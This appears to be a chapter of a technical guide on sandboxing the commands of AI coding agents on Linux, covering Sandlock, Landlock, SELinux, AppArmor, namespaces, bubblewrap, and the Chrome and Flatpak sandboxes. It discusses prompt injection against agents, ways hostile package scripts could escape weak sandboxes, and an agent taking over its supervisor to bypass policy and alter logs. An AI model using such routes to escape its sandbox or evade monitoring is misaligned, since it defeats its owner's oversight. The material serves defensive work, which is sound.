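### Pipelines with different permissions

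Sandlock can also split a task into stages, each in its own sandbox, and connect them with pipes. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads `/opt/data/secret.csv` and passes the text to a second program, which converts it to uppercase. The second program has no access to `/opt/data`, so if an attacker takes it over, it can use the text it receives but can't read any other file in that directory.

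The pipeline is intended to protect against prompt injection. An agent is most exposed when it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Wang and Zheng note that a single sandbox can't separate these capabilities, because a legitimate task often needs all three. With a pipeline, a developer can deny network access to the stage that processes untrusted content and keep that content away from the stage that has network access. The kernel enforces these limits even if hidden instructions lead a model to try to break them.

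However, Sandlock doesn't check what passes through a pipe, so a stage that an attacker controls can still send misleading data or further instructions to the next one. The developer also has to divide the task into stages in a way that still lets it work, and Sandlock can't check whether that division is sound.

Installing packages is awkward because `npm install` needs the network and runs untrusted scripts in the same step. A harness could download the packages with scripts turned off, then run the scripts in a second sandbox without network access. This would break packages whose scripts download more files, and the owner would have to decide whether to allow exceptions.

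### What the tests measured

The workstation on which Wang and Zheng ran their preliminary tests has a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory.

The evaluation began with ten checks of whether Sandlock correctly allowed or denied an operation. The first eight covered reads and writes inside and outside the permitted directories, connections to permitted and forbidden hosts, and pipeline stages with and without access to a private directory. The last two tested limits on processes and memory. Sandlock passed all ten.

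These checks show that the basic rules work against straightforward attempts to break them. They don't show how Sandlock withstands an attacker who changes arguments or symbolic links at the right moment, as Watson did with earlier tools. They also don't test connecting to the SSH agent. The Landlock version that Sandlock requires can restrict local sockets without a file name, but the SSH agent normally listens on a socket that has one. Anyone using Sandlock to protect SSH keys should test that case separately.

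The speed tests compared Sandlock with an ordinary process and with Docker:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76 percent of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76 percent of the speed without a sandbox |
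| Network round trip, median | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds | 19 microseconds |

The short startup delay makes it practical to put every command in a fresh sandbox, even if an agent runs dozens a minute. The Redis results are less informative because the kernel handled almost all of the work, and the supervisor was involved only when Redis bound its network port.

In the network test, two sandboxed programs exchanged 256-byte messages through the supervisor. The slowest one percent of round trips took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without a sandbox. Wang and Zheng consider this delay unimportant for agents, since a request to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds. The delay also seems unimportant for requests to a package registry.

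The more relevant slowdown for the running example would come from capturing file changes during `npm install`. None of the published speed tests measures it. MBOX's results for unpacking and compiling source code suggest that it could be noticeable, though MBOX used a different interception method on older hardware. Node.js and several common build tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but Wang and Zheng leave a systematic compatibility study for later.

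### What Sandlock has to trust

Sandlock assumes that the kernel, its own supervisor and the harness are trustworthy. It doesn't protect against kernel bugs, side channels (which leak information through effects such as timing) or programs that deliberately exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel, for running hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

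The memory limit is also weaker than a kernel-enforced one. The supervisor adds up the address space that a program requests, which can differ greatly from the memory it uses. Node.js reserves much more address space than it needs, so a limit low enough to protect the laptop might stop the tests. Wang and Zheng consider their limits adequate for accidental overuse but recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource controls, against deliberate attacks.

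The supervisor is ordinary software that runs under the owner's account and processes requests from programs that may be hostile. *Airlock* (2026) warns that an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the policy and alter the logs. Its design puts the policy checks, credentials and logging in a separate, hardware-isolated virtual machine, so that they survive even if the agent takes over the operating system. Sandlock has no such barrier. Taking over its supervisor would not remove the Landlock rules from programs already running in the sandbox, but it would give the attacker access to whatever the supervisor can reach, which includes the owner's SSH keys unless another sandbox encloses the supervisor.

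## Kernel rules for files and network access

Sandlock uses Landlock to enforce its fixed rules about files and ports without involving a supervisor. Landlock is a Linux Security Module (LSM), a kernel component that checks access after the kernel has identified the file, socket or other object. Landlock lets an ordinary process restrict itself and the programs it starts, whereas only an administrator can install rules for SELinux and AppArmor, two other LSMs that many Linux distributions switch on by default.

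### Where the check happens

In 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed adding SELinux to the kernel. Linus Torvalds declined because several groups were building rival security systems and had not agreed on a model. He told them to turn their systems into modules. The developers then added hooks, which are places where the kernel calls whichever modules are active. The hooks became part of Linux 2.6 in December 2003.

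Suppose a script opens `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`, which is a symbolic link to the owner's SSH key. The kernel copies the path into its own memory and follows the link to the key file. It checks the ordinary permission bits, which allow the access, and then calls the hook for opening files. The module receives the kernel's own record of the key file, so it doesn't have to resolve the path itself.

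This removes the races that Watson exploited in Systrace. If another thread overwrites the path in the program's memory, it has no effect because the kernel works from its own copy. If another process redirects the link before the kernel follows it, the kernel reaches a different file and the module checks that file. Redirecting the link later has no effect because the kernel already has the file.

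Network calls work the same way. The kernel copies the destination of a `connect` call into its own memory before it runs the hook, so a module can check the address and port that a seccomp filter cannot read.

A module can refuse an access that the permission bits allow, but it can't grant one that they forbid. Its protection depends on kernel developers having put a hook in front of every operation that matters. Because modules run inside the kernel, a program that exploits a kernel bug can switch them off.

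### SELinux and AppArmor

SELinux gives every file and every process a label, and its policy lists what processes with one label may do to files with another. Fedora's policy labels the files in `~/.ssh` as `ssh_home_t`. To keep `npm install` away from them, an administrator could invent a process label, `agent_tool_t`, and a file label for projects, `agent_project_t`, and write rules such as:

`allow agent_tool_t agent_project_t:file { open read write create };`

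No rule lets `agent_tool_t` use `ssh_home_t`, so SELinux blocks access to the keys. The administrator also has to relabel the project directory and have the harness start its commands under the new label. Without these steps, SELinux doesn't protect the keys, because Fedora runs the owner's programs under the label `unconfined_t`, which is allowed to read them.

AppArmor's rules use paths. A much shortened profile for the same purpose might be:

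```
profile agent-tool {
  /usr/** rix,
  /home/ana/project/** rwix,
  deny /home/ana/project/.git/hooks/** w,
}
```

The letters stand for reading, writing and executing under the same profile. AppArmor refuses access to anything the profile doesn't list, including the keys, and the last rule makes an exception inside the project. AppArmor checks these rules against the path of the file the kernel reaches after following any symbolic links, so a link can't be used to bypass them.

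SELinux and AppArmor treat moved files differently. If the owner moves a key into the project directory on the same disk, the key keeps its SELinux label and stays protected, but AppArmor applies the project's rule to the new path and no longer protects it. A copy of the key in that directory is a new file and normally takes the directory's label, so neither module protects it.

Both policies apply to every program on the machine, whether or not its user agrees, and this only works if ordinary accounts can't change them. If the owner's account could load a new policy, a package script running under that account could load one that permits reading the keys. But this restriction also means that a harness without administrator rights can't write a profile for each new project.

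### BPF programs on the same hooks

Since Linux 5.7, an administrator can also attach eBPF programs to the LSM hooks. The kernel verifies each program at load time and runs it whenever execution reaches the hook. This mechanism, called BPF LSM, allows custom rules without a new kernel module.

Cloudflare's *使用 eBPF Linux Security Module 即時修補 Linux 核心內的安全性漏洞* describes closing a kernel security hole with a small program attached to a kernel hook. Attackers had repeatedly gained administrator rights by first creating a user namespace, in which an ordinary user acts as administrator. Debian had a patch that let administrators forbid this, but similar patches never entered the main kernel. Cloudflare's program runs just before the kernel creates such a namespace. It checks the system call's number and flags, and refuses the request if the process lacks the necessary privilege.

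For an agent's sandbox, a BPF program on the `connect` hook could check the kernel's copy of the destination against a list of permitted addresses, without a supervisor. But loading the program requires administrator privileges (`CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON` on recent kernels), and the kernel may need a boot option to enable BPF LSM. As with SysComb, a harness could use such a program only if the laptop's owner had installed it first.

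### Building a Landlock ruleset

Landlock needs no privileges because a process can use it only to restrict itself and its descendants. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the module's manual, describes the procedure. In the running example, the harness starts a child process, which does the following before it runs npm:

1. It calls `landlock_create_ruleset` with a list of the rights that the ruleset handles, such as reading files, creating directories or connecting to TCP ports. The kernel returns a descriptor for the new, empty ruleset.
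2. For each directory that npm may use, it opens the directory and calls `landlock_add_rule` with the resulting descriptor and the rights to allow there. For the network, it gives a port number instead.
3. It sets the `no_new_privs` flag, for the same reason as with seccomp.
4. It calls `landlock_restrict_self`, and from then on the kernel enforces the ruleset.
5. It closes the ruleset's descriptor and runs npm with `execve`.

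The list in step 1 determines what the kernel denies by default. If the ruleset handles writing, the process can write only where a rule allows it. Otherwise, Landlock doesn't restrict writing. Salaün chose this design so that a kernel update would not make an existing sandbox stricter and break the program inside it. However, any right the developer forgets to list remains available everywhere.

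A rule refers to the directory itself, since step 2 passes a descriptor. If someone later renames the directory, the rule still applies to it.

Once a Landlock ruleset is in force, no process can remove it and every child inherits it, as with a seccomp filter. But Landlock doesn't restrict files the process had already opened, so the harness must make sure the child doesn't inherit descriptors for anything sensitive.

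Landlock is small enough to test thoroughly, which was one of Anderson's requirements. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, reports that tests cover 91.6 percent of its 2,571 lines. But Landlock depends on the rest of the kernel, which is much larger, to call it correctly.

### How rules combine

When a process tries to open a file, Landlock looks for rules on the file and on each parent directory up to the root. It allows the access if the rules it finds together grant the requested rights. For `/home/ana/project/src/index.js`, it would find the rule for `project`. For `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, it would reach the root without finding a rule and deny access.

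Rules within one Landlock ruleset can only add rights, and Landlock has no equivalent of AppArmor's `deny`. If one rule allows reading and writing in `project` and another allows only reading in `project/.git/hooks`, the process can still write to the hooks because the rule for `project` covers them.

A process that enforces a second Landlock ruleset adds another layer, and an access succeeds only if every layer allows it. For example, if a test runner enforces a ruleset that handles TCP connections and allows none, it loses the connections that its parent's ruleset permits. A new layer cannot restore access that an older one refuses. A program that sandboxes itself can therefore run inside a harness's sandbox without any coordination between the two, up to Landlock's limit of 16 layers.

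Because rights depend on a file's directory, a process could gain more access to a file by moving it. For example, a script that isn't allowed to write to a file could move it to a directory where writing is allowed. Landlock prevents this with a separate right to move or link files between directories, which it denies by default, even if the ruleset doesn't mention it. A process needs this right in both directories, and even then, the move can't give it more rights over the file.

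### A ruleset for npm install

The ruleset below is for `npm install` on a system like Ubuntu. It handles all the file and network rights that Landlock offers, and it confines signals and local sockets to the sandbox.

| Object | Rights |
|---|---|
| `/usr` | Read, execute |
| `/etc`, `/run/systemd/resolve` | Read |
| `/dev/null` | Read, write |
| `/home/ana/project` | Read, execute |
| `/home/ana/project/node_modules` | Read, write, execute, create, delete, move |
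| `/home/ana/project/package-lock.json` | Write, truncate |
| `/tmp/agent-7` | Read, write, execute, create, delete, move |
| TCP port 443 | Connect |
| TCP and UDP port 53 | Connect and send, for looking up host names |
| UDP port 0 | Bind, so that the kernel can assign a local port for the lookups |

The rules include `/run/systemd/resolve` because on Ubuntu `/etc/resolv.conf`, which names the DNS server, is a symbolic link to a file in that directory. If the owner installed Node.js in the home directory, as many developers do, that directory needs a rule as well. The harness creates `node_modules` in advance, because a rule needs an existing directory, and sets `HOME` to `/tmp/agent-7` so that npm keeps a private cache there.

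The project directory as a whole is read-only, which protects the Git hooks and the agent's configuration without a separate rule. The rule for `package-lock.json` works as long as npm overwrites the file in place. A program that writes a new file and renames it over the old one would need permission to create files in the project directory. Husky, a popular tool that sets up Git hooks during installation, could not set them up under these rules.

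A hostile package script would get these results:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Open the SSH key, directly or through a symbolic link | Fails |
| Create a hard link to the key inside `node_modules` | Fails, because `~/.ssh` lacks the right to link files elsewhere |
| Read the harness's memory through `ptrace` | Fails, because Landlock lets a process trace only processes in its own sandbox or one nested inside it |
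| Connect to the SSH agent | Fails on Linux 7.1 and later, works on older kernels |
| Write a Git hook | Fails |
| Find out whether the key exists, and its size and date | Works |
| Change the permissions of the key with `chmod` | Works |
| Send the project's source code to any server on port 443 | Works |

The last result is the most serious for the project. Landlock's network rules specify only port numbers, so they can't distinguish the package registry from an attacker's server. Sandlock therefore passes rules about hosts to its supervisor.

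Landlock's early TCP rules also affected related protocols such as Multipath TCP, a version of TCP that can use several network connections at once. Salaün treats that as a bug, and fixed kernels apply the rules only to plain TCP. If the kernel supports Multipath TCP, a script can therefore use it to connect to a port that the ruleset forbids. An ordinary server will accept the connection because Multipath TCP falls back to plain TCP. A seccomp filter can prevent this by rejecting `socket` calls that specify Multipath TCP's protocol number.

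The tests are harder to restrict with Landlock. They may contact only servers that they start themselves, but a rule that allows connections to port 3000 on the laptop also allows connections to port 3000 on every other machine. Many tests also let the kernel choose a free port, so Landlock would need a rule for each of the roughly 28,000 ports in the default range. Giving the tests their own network is simpler.

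### What each version added

Landlock began with file rules and has gained new kinds of restriction through numbered versions of its interface, which the manual calls ABI versions.

| Version | Linux | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
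| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Special commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals, and local sockets without a file name |
| 7 | 6.15 | Control over logging |
| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Local sockets with a file name |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports, and silencing selected log messages |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same call that enforces the ruleset |
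| 12 | Probably 7.4 | Namespaces and administrator privileges |

According to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026 and 7.4 was still in testing in November. The stable kernel maintainer plans to make 7.3 the year's long-term release, so systems that stay on it may lack version 12 for years.

Version 9 matters most for the SSH keys because it covers the SSH agent's socket. A sandboxed program can still connect to sockets that programs in the same sandbox created.

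Version 12 addresses the problem Cloudflare dealt with. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the proposal for it, notes that security advisories in 2026 recommended turning off user namespaces for ordinary users, which would also stop programs from using them for isolation. Container tools that use seccomp to deny new namespaces have to block `clone3` entirely. With version 12, a harness can deny new namespaces to one command without affecting the rest of the laptop.

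The logging in version 7 helps explain why a command failed. By default, Landlock records refusals only until the sandboxed process runs a new program, on the assumption that developers know their own program's behaviour better than that of other programs. To record what `npm install` tried to do, a harness has to turn on logging for new programs. The Landlock project's newsletter recommends checking sandboxed programs on Linux 6.15 and adjusting the policy if refusals appear.

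Even in version 12, Landlock cannot restrict several operations. Salaün lists `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates; `chmod` and `chown`, which change its permissions and owner; and a few others. A seccomp filter is a poor substitute because it would have to refuse `chmod` for every file, and npm uses `chmod` to make command-line tools executable. Landlock also cannot limit memory use or the number of processes.

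### Weaker rules on older kernels

A Landlock ruleset causes an error if it includes an access right the kernel doesn't support. Salaün therefore recommends that programs first check the kernel's Landlock version, remove the unsupported rights and enforce the rest. If Landlock is unavailable, the manual's sample code prints a message and continues without a sandbox.

This makes sense for a document viewer that sandboxes itself in case of a bug, because it has to run on many kernels and partial protection is better than none. It is much riskier for a harness, whose user may let the agent work unattended because there is a sandbox. Debian 12 ships with Linux 6.1, which supports only version 2 of Landlock, so the ruleset for `npm install` would lose its network rules and its protection of the SSH agent. Landlock could not stop truncation either, so a package script could empty any file on the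 laptop that the owner can write. The command line would look the same as on a new kernel, and the tests would pass.

Wang and Zheng set a minimum kernel version for Sandlock so that it wouldn't silently drop rules. The minimum corresponds to version 6 of Landlock, and a separate command reports which features the kernel supports. But a fixed minimum covers only what that version can restrict, and a harness that relies on Landlock to block access to the SSH agent needs version 9. A harness should work out the minimum from its policy. If the kernel doesn't meet that minimum, the harness should either enforce the missing rule with another mechanism or tell the owner exactly what is unprotected.

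The kernel's release number doesn't reliably indicate whether Landlock is available, because a distribution can leave Landlock out when it builds the kernel or disable it at startup. An older kernel may also lack fixes for bugs in Landlock. One bug let a program gain rights over files by renaming or linking them after someone had moved their directory out of a bind mount (a second location at which the same files appear). Salaün advises nearly all programs not to test for individual fixes, since turning off the sandbox over one missing fix would usually leave the system less secure.

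### Capsicum, pledge and unveil

Other systems make it easier for a program's own developers to restrict it. Capsicum, which Watson helped to design after his work on Systrace, has been part of FreeBSD since 2012. A program opens the files and connections it needs and then calls `cap_enter`. From then on it can't open a file by its absolute path or connect to a new network address. It can still use the descriptors it holds, and open files below a directory for which it has a descriptor. It can also limit what each descriptor allows, for example to reading. These descriptors are close to the capabilities that Miller and colleagues contrasted with ambient authority.

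The network tool tcpdump suits this approach well. It opens the network interface and enters capability mode before it starts interpreting packets, the step at which a malicious packet could exploit a bug. In capability mode it cannot contact a DNS server directly, so a helper process looks up host names for it.

Linux 7.3 added something similar for files. Root.cz's *Linuxové jádro 7.3 zlepšuje správu VRAM a zrychluje Btrfs*, a Czech report on the release, describes failfs, a file system in which ordinary operations on paths fail. A process can make failfs its root directory with a new system call, `fchroot`, after which it can reach files only through descriptors it had already opened.

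OpenBSD's calls are simpler. A program that only needs to read a project could contain these lines:

```
unveil("/home/ana/project", "r");
unveil(NULL, NULL);
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
```

The first call makes the project directory visible for reading and hides the rest of the file system. The second prevents further `unveil` calls. The third limits the program to basic operations and reading files. The kernel kills the program if it later tries to open a network connection. The words "stdio" and "rpath" each stand for a group of related operations, so the developer doesn't have to list system calls, and OpenBSD can update the groups together with its C library.

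These restrictions work because the developer knows what the program does and when it needs less access. Unmodified commands are harder to restrict this way. Node.js, for example, opens modules by absolute path, so it would fail almost immediately in Capsicum's capability mode. On OpenBSD, when a restricted process starts another program through `execve`, the new program runs without the restrictions by default, because each program is supposed to set its own. The developer can limit the new program through the second argument of `pledge`, but those limits must allow everything the program does.

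Landlock also relies on a process to restrict itself. In the running example, the harness's child process does this before it replaces itself with npm, so the package scripts inherit the rules without having to apply them.

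## Giving a program its own view of the system

Under the Landlock rules for `npm install`, a package script can't read the SSH key, but it can find out that the key exists and change the key file's permissions. Linux can also use namespaces to give the script a view of the system where `~/.ssh` doesn't exist. A namespace gives a group of processes their own version of something that programs normally share, such as the directory tree or the network interfaces. According to *namespaces(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, changes to the shared resource are visible to other processes in the namespace but not to processes outside it.

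### What disappears in each namespace

| Namespace | What disappears from the program's view | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | Every directory that the launcher leaves out | Using the directories it includes |
| Process (PID) | All processes outside the sandbox | Listing and stopping its own processes |
| Network | The laptop's network interfaces and the servers listening on them | Connecting to its own servers |
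| User | All user and group IDs that the launcher leaves out | Acting under the owner's ID |

In a new mount namespace, the launcher can start with an empty in-memory file system, use bind mounts to add the directories the program needs, and make the result the program's root directory. If the program then tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the kernel looks in this smaller tree and finds no `.ssh`.

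In a PID namespace, processes outside the sandbox have no process number, so the program can't identify them in a call to stop or trace them. The launcher must also mount a new `/proc`, the directory where Linux lists running processes, because the old one still lists processes outside the sandbox.

Creating a mount, PID or network namespace normally requires administrator privileges. A process without root can still create one if it first creates a user namespace, which gives it those privileges inside that namespace. According to Debian's *user_namespaces.7*, the process remains unprivileged for operations outside. It can then mount directories in its own view, but it can't read another user's files, because the kernel still checks file permissions against its real user ID.

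### Hiding a file and forbidding access to it

A program that tries to open a file gets "permission denied" if Landlock blocks it and "no such file" if a mount namespace hides it. Hiding the file also blocks calls that Landlock can't restrict, such as `stat` and `chmod`. Programs also tend to cope better with missing files than with unreadable ones. For example, npm uses its defaults if the owner has no `.npmrc`, but it may stop if it finds one it can't read.

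Hiding a file removes its name, but the program can still use any open descriptor for the file that it inherited or received. Mounting a directory exposes everything below it, so a `.env` file in a mounted project stays visible unless the launcher mounts something over it.

If a program needs to read something but not change it, the launcher can't hide it and has to mount it read-only instead. A harness can also apply Landlock inside the namespace, which still protects the keys if someone mounts the home directory by mistake.

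### Limits on memory, processor time and processes

A faulty test can start processes until the laptop stops responding, and a PID namespace doesn't prevent this. Linux limits resource use with control groups, or cgroups, which organise processes in a hierarchy and distribute resources along it (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). Each group is a directory with files that hold its limits, and new processes join their parent's group.

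`memory.max` limits the group's memory. If the group reaches the limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. Unlike Sandlock's limit, `memory.max` counts the memory that programs use rather than the address space they reserve. `cpu.max` limits processor time by pausing the group until the next period once it has used its quota. `pids.max` limits the number of processes and threads, and attempts to create more fail.

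On most distributions, a harness can set such limits without root by putting `systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=4G -p TasksMax=500` in front of a command.

### A bubblewrap command for the tests

Bubblewrap is a small launcher, run as `bwrap`. Its documentation describes it as a tool for constructing sandboxes and "not a complete, ready-made sandbox", because its arguments determine how much protection it gives. The command below runs the tests from the running example on a system like Ubuntu, with Node.js in `/usr`. The line numbers are only for reference.

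```
 1  bwrap
 2    --ro-bind /usr /usr  --ro-bind /etc /etc
 3    --symlink usr/bin /bin  --symlink usr/lib /lib
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
 4    --proc /proc  --dev /dev  --tmpfs /tmp
 5    --tmpfs /home/ana
 6    --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project
 7    --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git
 8    --unshare-all
 9    --unshare-user  --disable-userns
10    --new-session
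11    --die-with-parent
12    --clearenv  --setenv PATH /usr/bin  --setenv HOME /home/ana
13    --chdir /home/ana/project
14    npm test
```

| Line | What it prevents | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Changing installed programs or system settings | Running Node.js, npm and compilers |
| 4 | Reading other programs' temporary files and using most devices | Private temporary files and basic devices such as `/dev/null` |
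| 5 | Finding anything in the owner's home directory | Writing to an empty home in memory, which disappears afterwards |
| 6 | Nothing, since it makes the project available | Reading and changing the project's files |
| 7 | Changing Git's hooks or settings | `git log` and `git diff` |
| 8 | Seeing or stopping outside processes, and using the network | Connecting to servers that the tests start |
| 9 | Creating more user namespaces | Most tests, but not browsers that use namespaces to sandbox themselves |
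| 10 | Typing commands into the owner's terminal | Printing output |
| 11 | Leaving a process running after the command ends | Background processes during the tests |
| 12 | Reading tokens from the harness's environment variables | Tests that need no other variables |

Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* states that bubblewrap applies file-system options in the order given. If line 5 came after line 6, the empty home directory would hide the project.

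Line 7 mounts all of `.git`, not just the hooks directory, because a script could otherwise change Git's settings to use another hooks directory, or rename `.git` and put a new one in its place. The mount prevents renaming because the kernel refuses to rename a mount point. The agent's configuration files need the same protection, and the harness has to create any that don't exist yet so that a script can't create them.

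Line 10 is easy to forget. If it is missing and no seccomp filter blocks the terminal command `TIOCSTI`, a program can insert keystrokes into the owner's terminal, and the owner's shell then runs them outside the sandbox.

The command also hides the SSH agent's socket, whether it is in the home directory, `/tmp` or `/run`. Landlock can do this only on Linux 7.1 or later. The network rule suits the tests because the new network namespace has only a loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to connect to each other. A test can start a server on any port and connect to it, but it can't reach a database listening on the same port on the laptop.

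`npm install` needs two changes. The options `--overlay-src /home/ana/.npm --tmp-overlay /home/ana/.npm`, placed after line 5, let npm read the owner's download cache while its writes go to temporary storage. npm also has to reach the registry, but bubblewrap can't limit network access to a single server. Adding `--share-net` after line 8 restores access to the entire network, including the laptop's local services. A safer option is to leave the network off and mount a local socket that leads to an egress proxy, a process outside the sandbox through which all permitted traffic must pass. npm connects to proxies over TCP, so a small program inside the sandbox must forward its connections to that socket.

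Each additional mount can weaken the sandbox. Bubblewrap's documentation gives the example of the socket for D-Bus, which desktop programs use to send each other requests. A program that can connect to it may be able to get systemd, the service manager, to run commands outside the sandbox.

In the blog post *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, a developer adapts such a command for convenience. He runs all of Claude Code inside bubblewrap, without permission prompts. The system directories are read-only and `~/.ssh` is absent, but the network stays on because the agent has to contact its model and search the web. He accepts that the agent could leak the current project and its access keys, and suggests giving each project separate keys to limit the damage.

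His command also makes `~/.claude` and `~/.cache` writable. A hostile package could plant settings in `~/.claude` that run commands in a later session outside the sandbox. He uses neither a PID namespace nor `--new-session`, so the agent can stop the owner's other programs and, where the kernel still permits it, type into the terminal.

### Bubblewrap, Firejail, nsjail and minijail

| Launcher | Privilege it needs | Defaults | Intended use |
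|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | None, if ordinary users can create user namespaces | An empty file system, with the network on | A component for other tools, such as Flatpak |
| Firejail | Its program file runs as root | A ready-made profile for each known program, usually with `~/.ssh` hidden and the network on | Desktop programs that users start themselves |
| nsjail | None for most uses, with user namespaces | New namespaces, no network and tight resource limits | Network services, programming contests and testing with malformed input |
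| minijail | Usually starts as root and then gives it up | Only the restrictions that the caller requests | System services on ChromeOS and Android |

Firejail is the easiest to start with, because typing `firejail` before a program's name is often enough to sandbox it. But its profiles mostly list what to hide, so secrets in the home directory that they don't list may remain visible.

nsjail's default limits would probably break `npm install`. A process can open only 32 files at once, write files of up to 1 MB and reserve 4 GB of address space, which suits a small programming-contest entry better than a package manager.

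### Launchers that run as root

Before ordinary users could create user namespaces, a launcher needed root to set up other kinds of namespace. Developers often set the set-user-ID bit on the launcher's program file, as on `sudo`, so that it always ran as root. The user still controls such a launcher's arguments and working directory, so a bug in a launcher meant to protect one account's files can give any local user control of the whole machine.

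Bubblewrap's developers tried to keep this risk small. They criticised Firejail for combining a root program with many desktop features, which makes it harder to audit. Their own launcher kept only a few administrator powers and always accessed files as the calling user, so it couldn't open a file that the user couldn't. (In 2022, a flaw in Firejail's option for joining an existing sandbox did let local users become root.)

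Bubblewrap had such flaws too. *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (McVittie, 2026) describes one in versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1. The launcher divided its setup between a privileged and an unprivileged part, but a user could attach to the unprivileged part with `ptrace` and use it to make the privileged part perform privileged operations. This flaw and two older ones, from 2016 and 2020, mattered only where bubblewrap ran as root. Debian had already stopped installing it that way in version 11, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux in version 8. Bubblewrap 0.12.0, released in August 2026, no longer supports such installations.

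A sandboxing tool can still have security flaws when it runs without root. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, reports one in all versions before 0.12.0. While bubblewrap prepares a sandbox, the real file system is still reachable at `/oldroot`. If bubblewrap had to create a file or directory below a symbolic link that pointed there, it followed the link and created it on the real system. The fix uses `openat2` to keep path lookups inside the new root.

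An agent harness could run into this because it starts one sandbox after another in the same project. A package could plant a link during installation, and bubblewrap could follow it while preparing the sandbox for the tests. The file would belong to the owner's account rather than to root, so this is much less serious than the `ptrace` flaw, but something outside the project could still change.

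### How Chrome confines web pages

Chrome runs the code of web pages in processes called renderers, and its developers assume attackers will take over some of them. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes two layers of protection. Namespaces cut a renderer off from files, other processes and the network, and a seccomp filter reduces the kernel code it can reach.

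A seccomp filter alone would be hard to get right. For example, a filter that permits opening files may let one process interfere with another through the other process's entries in `/proc`. A renderer with a PID namespace and an empty root directory has no such entries to open.

Chrome used a root helper for this before it could rely on user namespaces, and still keeps it for systems that lack them. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the helper creates PID and network namespaces, moves the process into an empty, read-only root directory and prevents ordinary processes from tracing it. It then drops its administrator powers and returns to the user's account.

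A renderer still needs data from outside, so it sends requests to more privileged processes. In *How does renderer process access filesystem on linux?*, Jiang (2023) asked the Chromium developers how a renderer loads a file when its filter returns an error for the call. They answered that it can't load the file itself and has to send a request to another process. For example, the browser process shows the dialogue for a file upload.

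Chrome's graphics process needs a different arrangement because it uses drivers and libraries that open files themselves. Its filter turns each call to open a file into a signal, and a handler inside the process sends the path to a broker, a helper that Chrome starts before switching on the sandbox. If the file is on a fixed list, the broker opens it and returns a descriptor, as Ostia's supervisor did. According to the broker's source code (Chromium, 2012), third-party libraries try to open many files they don't need. To save the broker work, the graphics process discards requests that the broker would refuse, but the broker still checks each request it receives.

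Chrome can be this strict because its developers wrote the renderer to request the resources it needs. npm and most test tools open files and connections themselves, so a harness has to give them a more complete view of the system.

### Flatpak and its permissions

Flatpak distributes desktop programs for Linux and uses bubblewrap to run each in its own view of the system. By default, a program can't access the user's documents. To open one, it sends a request to a service called a portal, which shows a file dialogue from outside the sandbox. The user gives the program access to a file by choosing it in the dialogue.

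The program has to call the portal, but many older programs open files directly. Volunteers who package someone else's program often can't change this, so they give it access to the whole home directory or nearly the whole file system.

*A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) examined 283 programs available both as Flatpaks and as Snaps, the format used by Ubuntu. Of the Flatpaks, 27.6 percent could access the host's files and another 14.1 percent could access the home directory, nearly always with write permission. These 41.7 percent could escape the sandbox by adding a command to `~/.bashrc` that runs when the owner next opens a terminal. Of the Snaps, 9.9 percent ran without confinement. A Snap with access to the home directory can't change hidden files such as `.bashrc`, because AppArmor can exclude them by path.

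These figures count dangerous permissions, not unnecessary ones. To find permissions that programs didn't need, the team tested those whose Flatpak and Snap versions disagreed about access to files or the network:

| | Flatpak | Snap |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded file access | 2 | 13 |
| Missing file access | 10 | 7 |
| Unneeded network access | 5 | 37 |
| Missing network access | 9 | 0 |

The tests covered file access in 32 programs and network access in 51. They understate the problem, since they missed programs where both packagers made the same mistake. They also counted file access as needed if a program used any file, even if access to one folder would have been enough. Still, few Flatpaks had access they never used, which suggests that most of the broad permissions came from programs that open files themselves rather than from careless packagers.

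The data are from 2020 and 2021, when packagers were already improving their policies. Over ten months, they changed the permissions of about 30 percent of the programs, mostly making them narrower. The packager of the messaging program Signal, for example, replaced access to the whole home directory with access to specific folders.

A portal works when a person opens one document at a time. It would not suit `npm install`, which opens thousands of files while the owner may be away from the laptop.

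### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces let bubblewrap and Chrome build sandboxes without root. But they also give ordinary programs access to kernel code that only administrators could previously use, such as the code for mounting file systems and configuring the firewall. Kernel developers had written much of this code assuming its users were trusted. Bubblewrap's documentation cites a 2016 flaw, CVE-2016-3135, that let ordinary users become root by using user namespaces to reach the firewall code.

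Some distributions responded by turning off user namespaces for ordinary users, to protect the kernel. Debian's notes on bubblewrap describe two kernel settings that do this. Bubblewrap then can't work unless it runs as root, which current versions don't allow, so a harness loses its usual sandbox.

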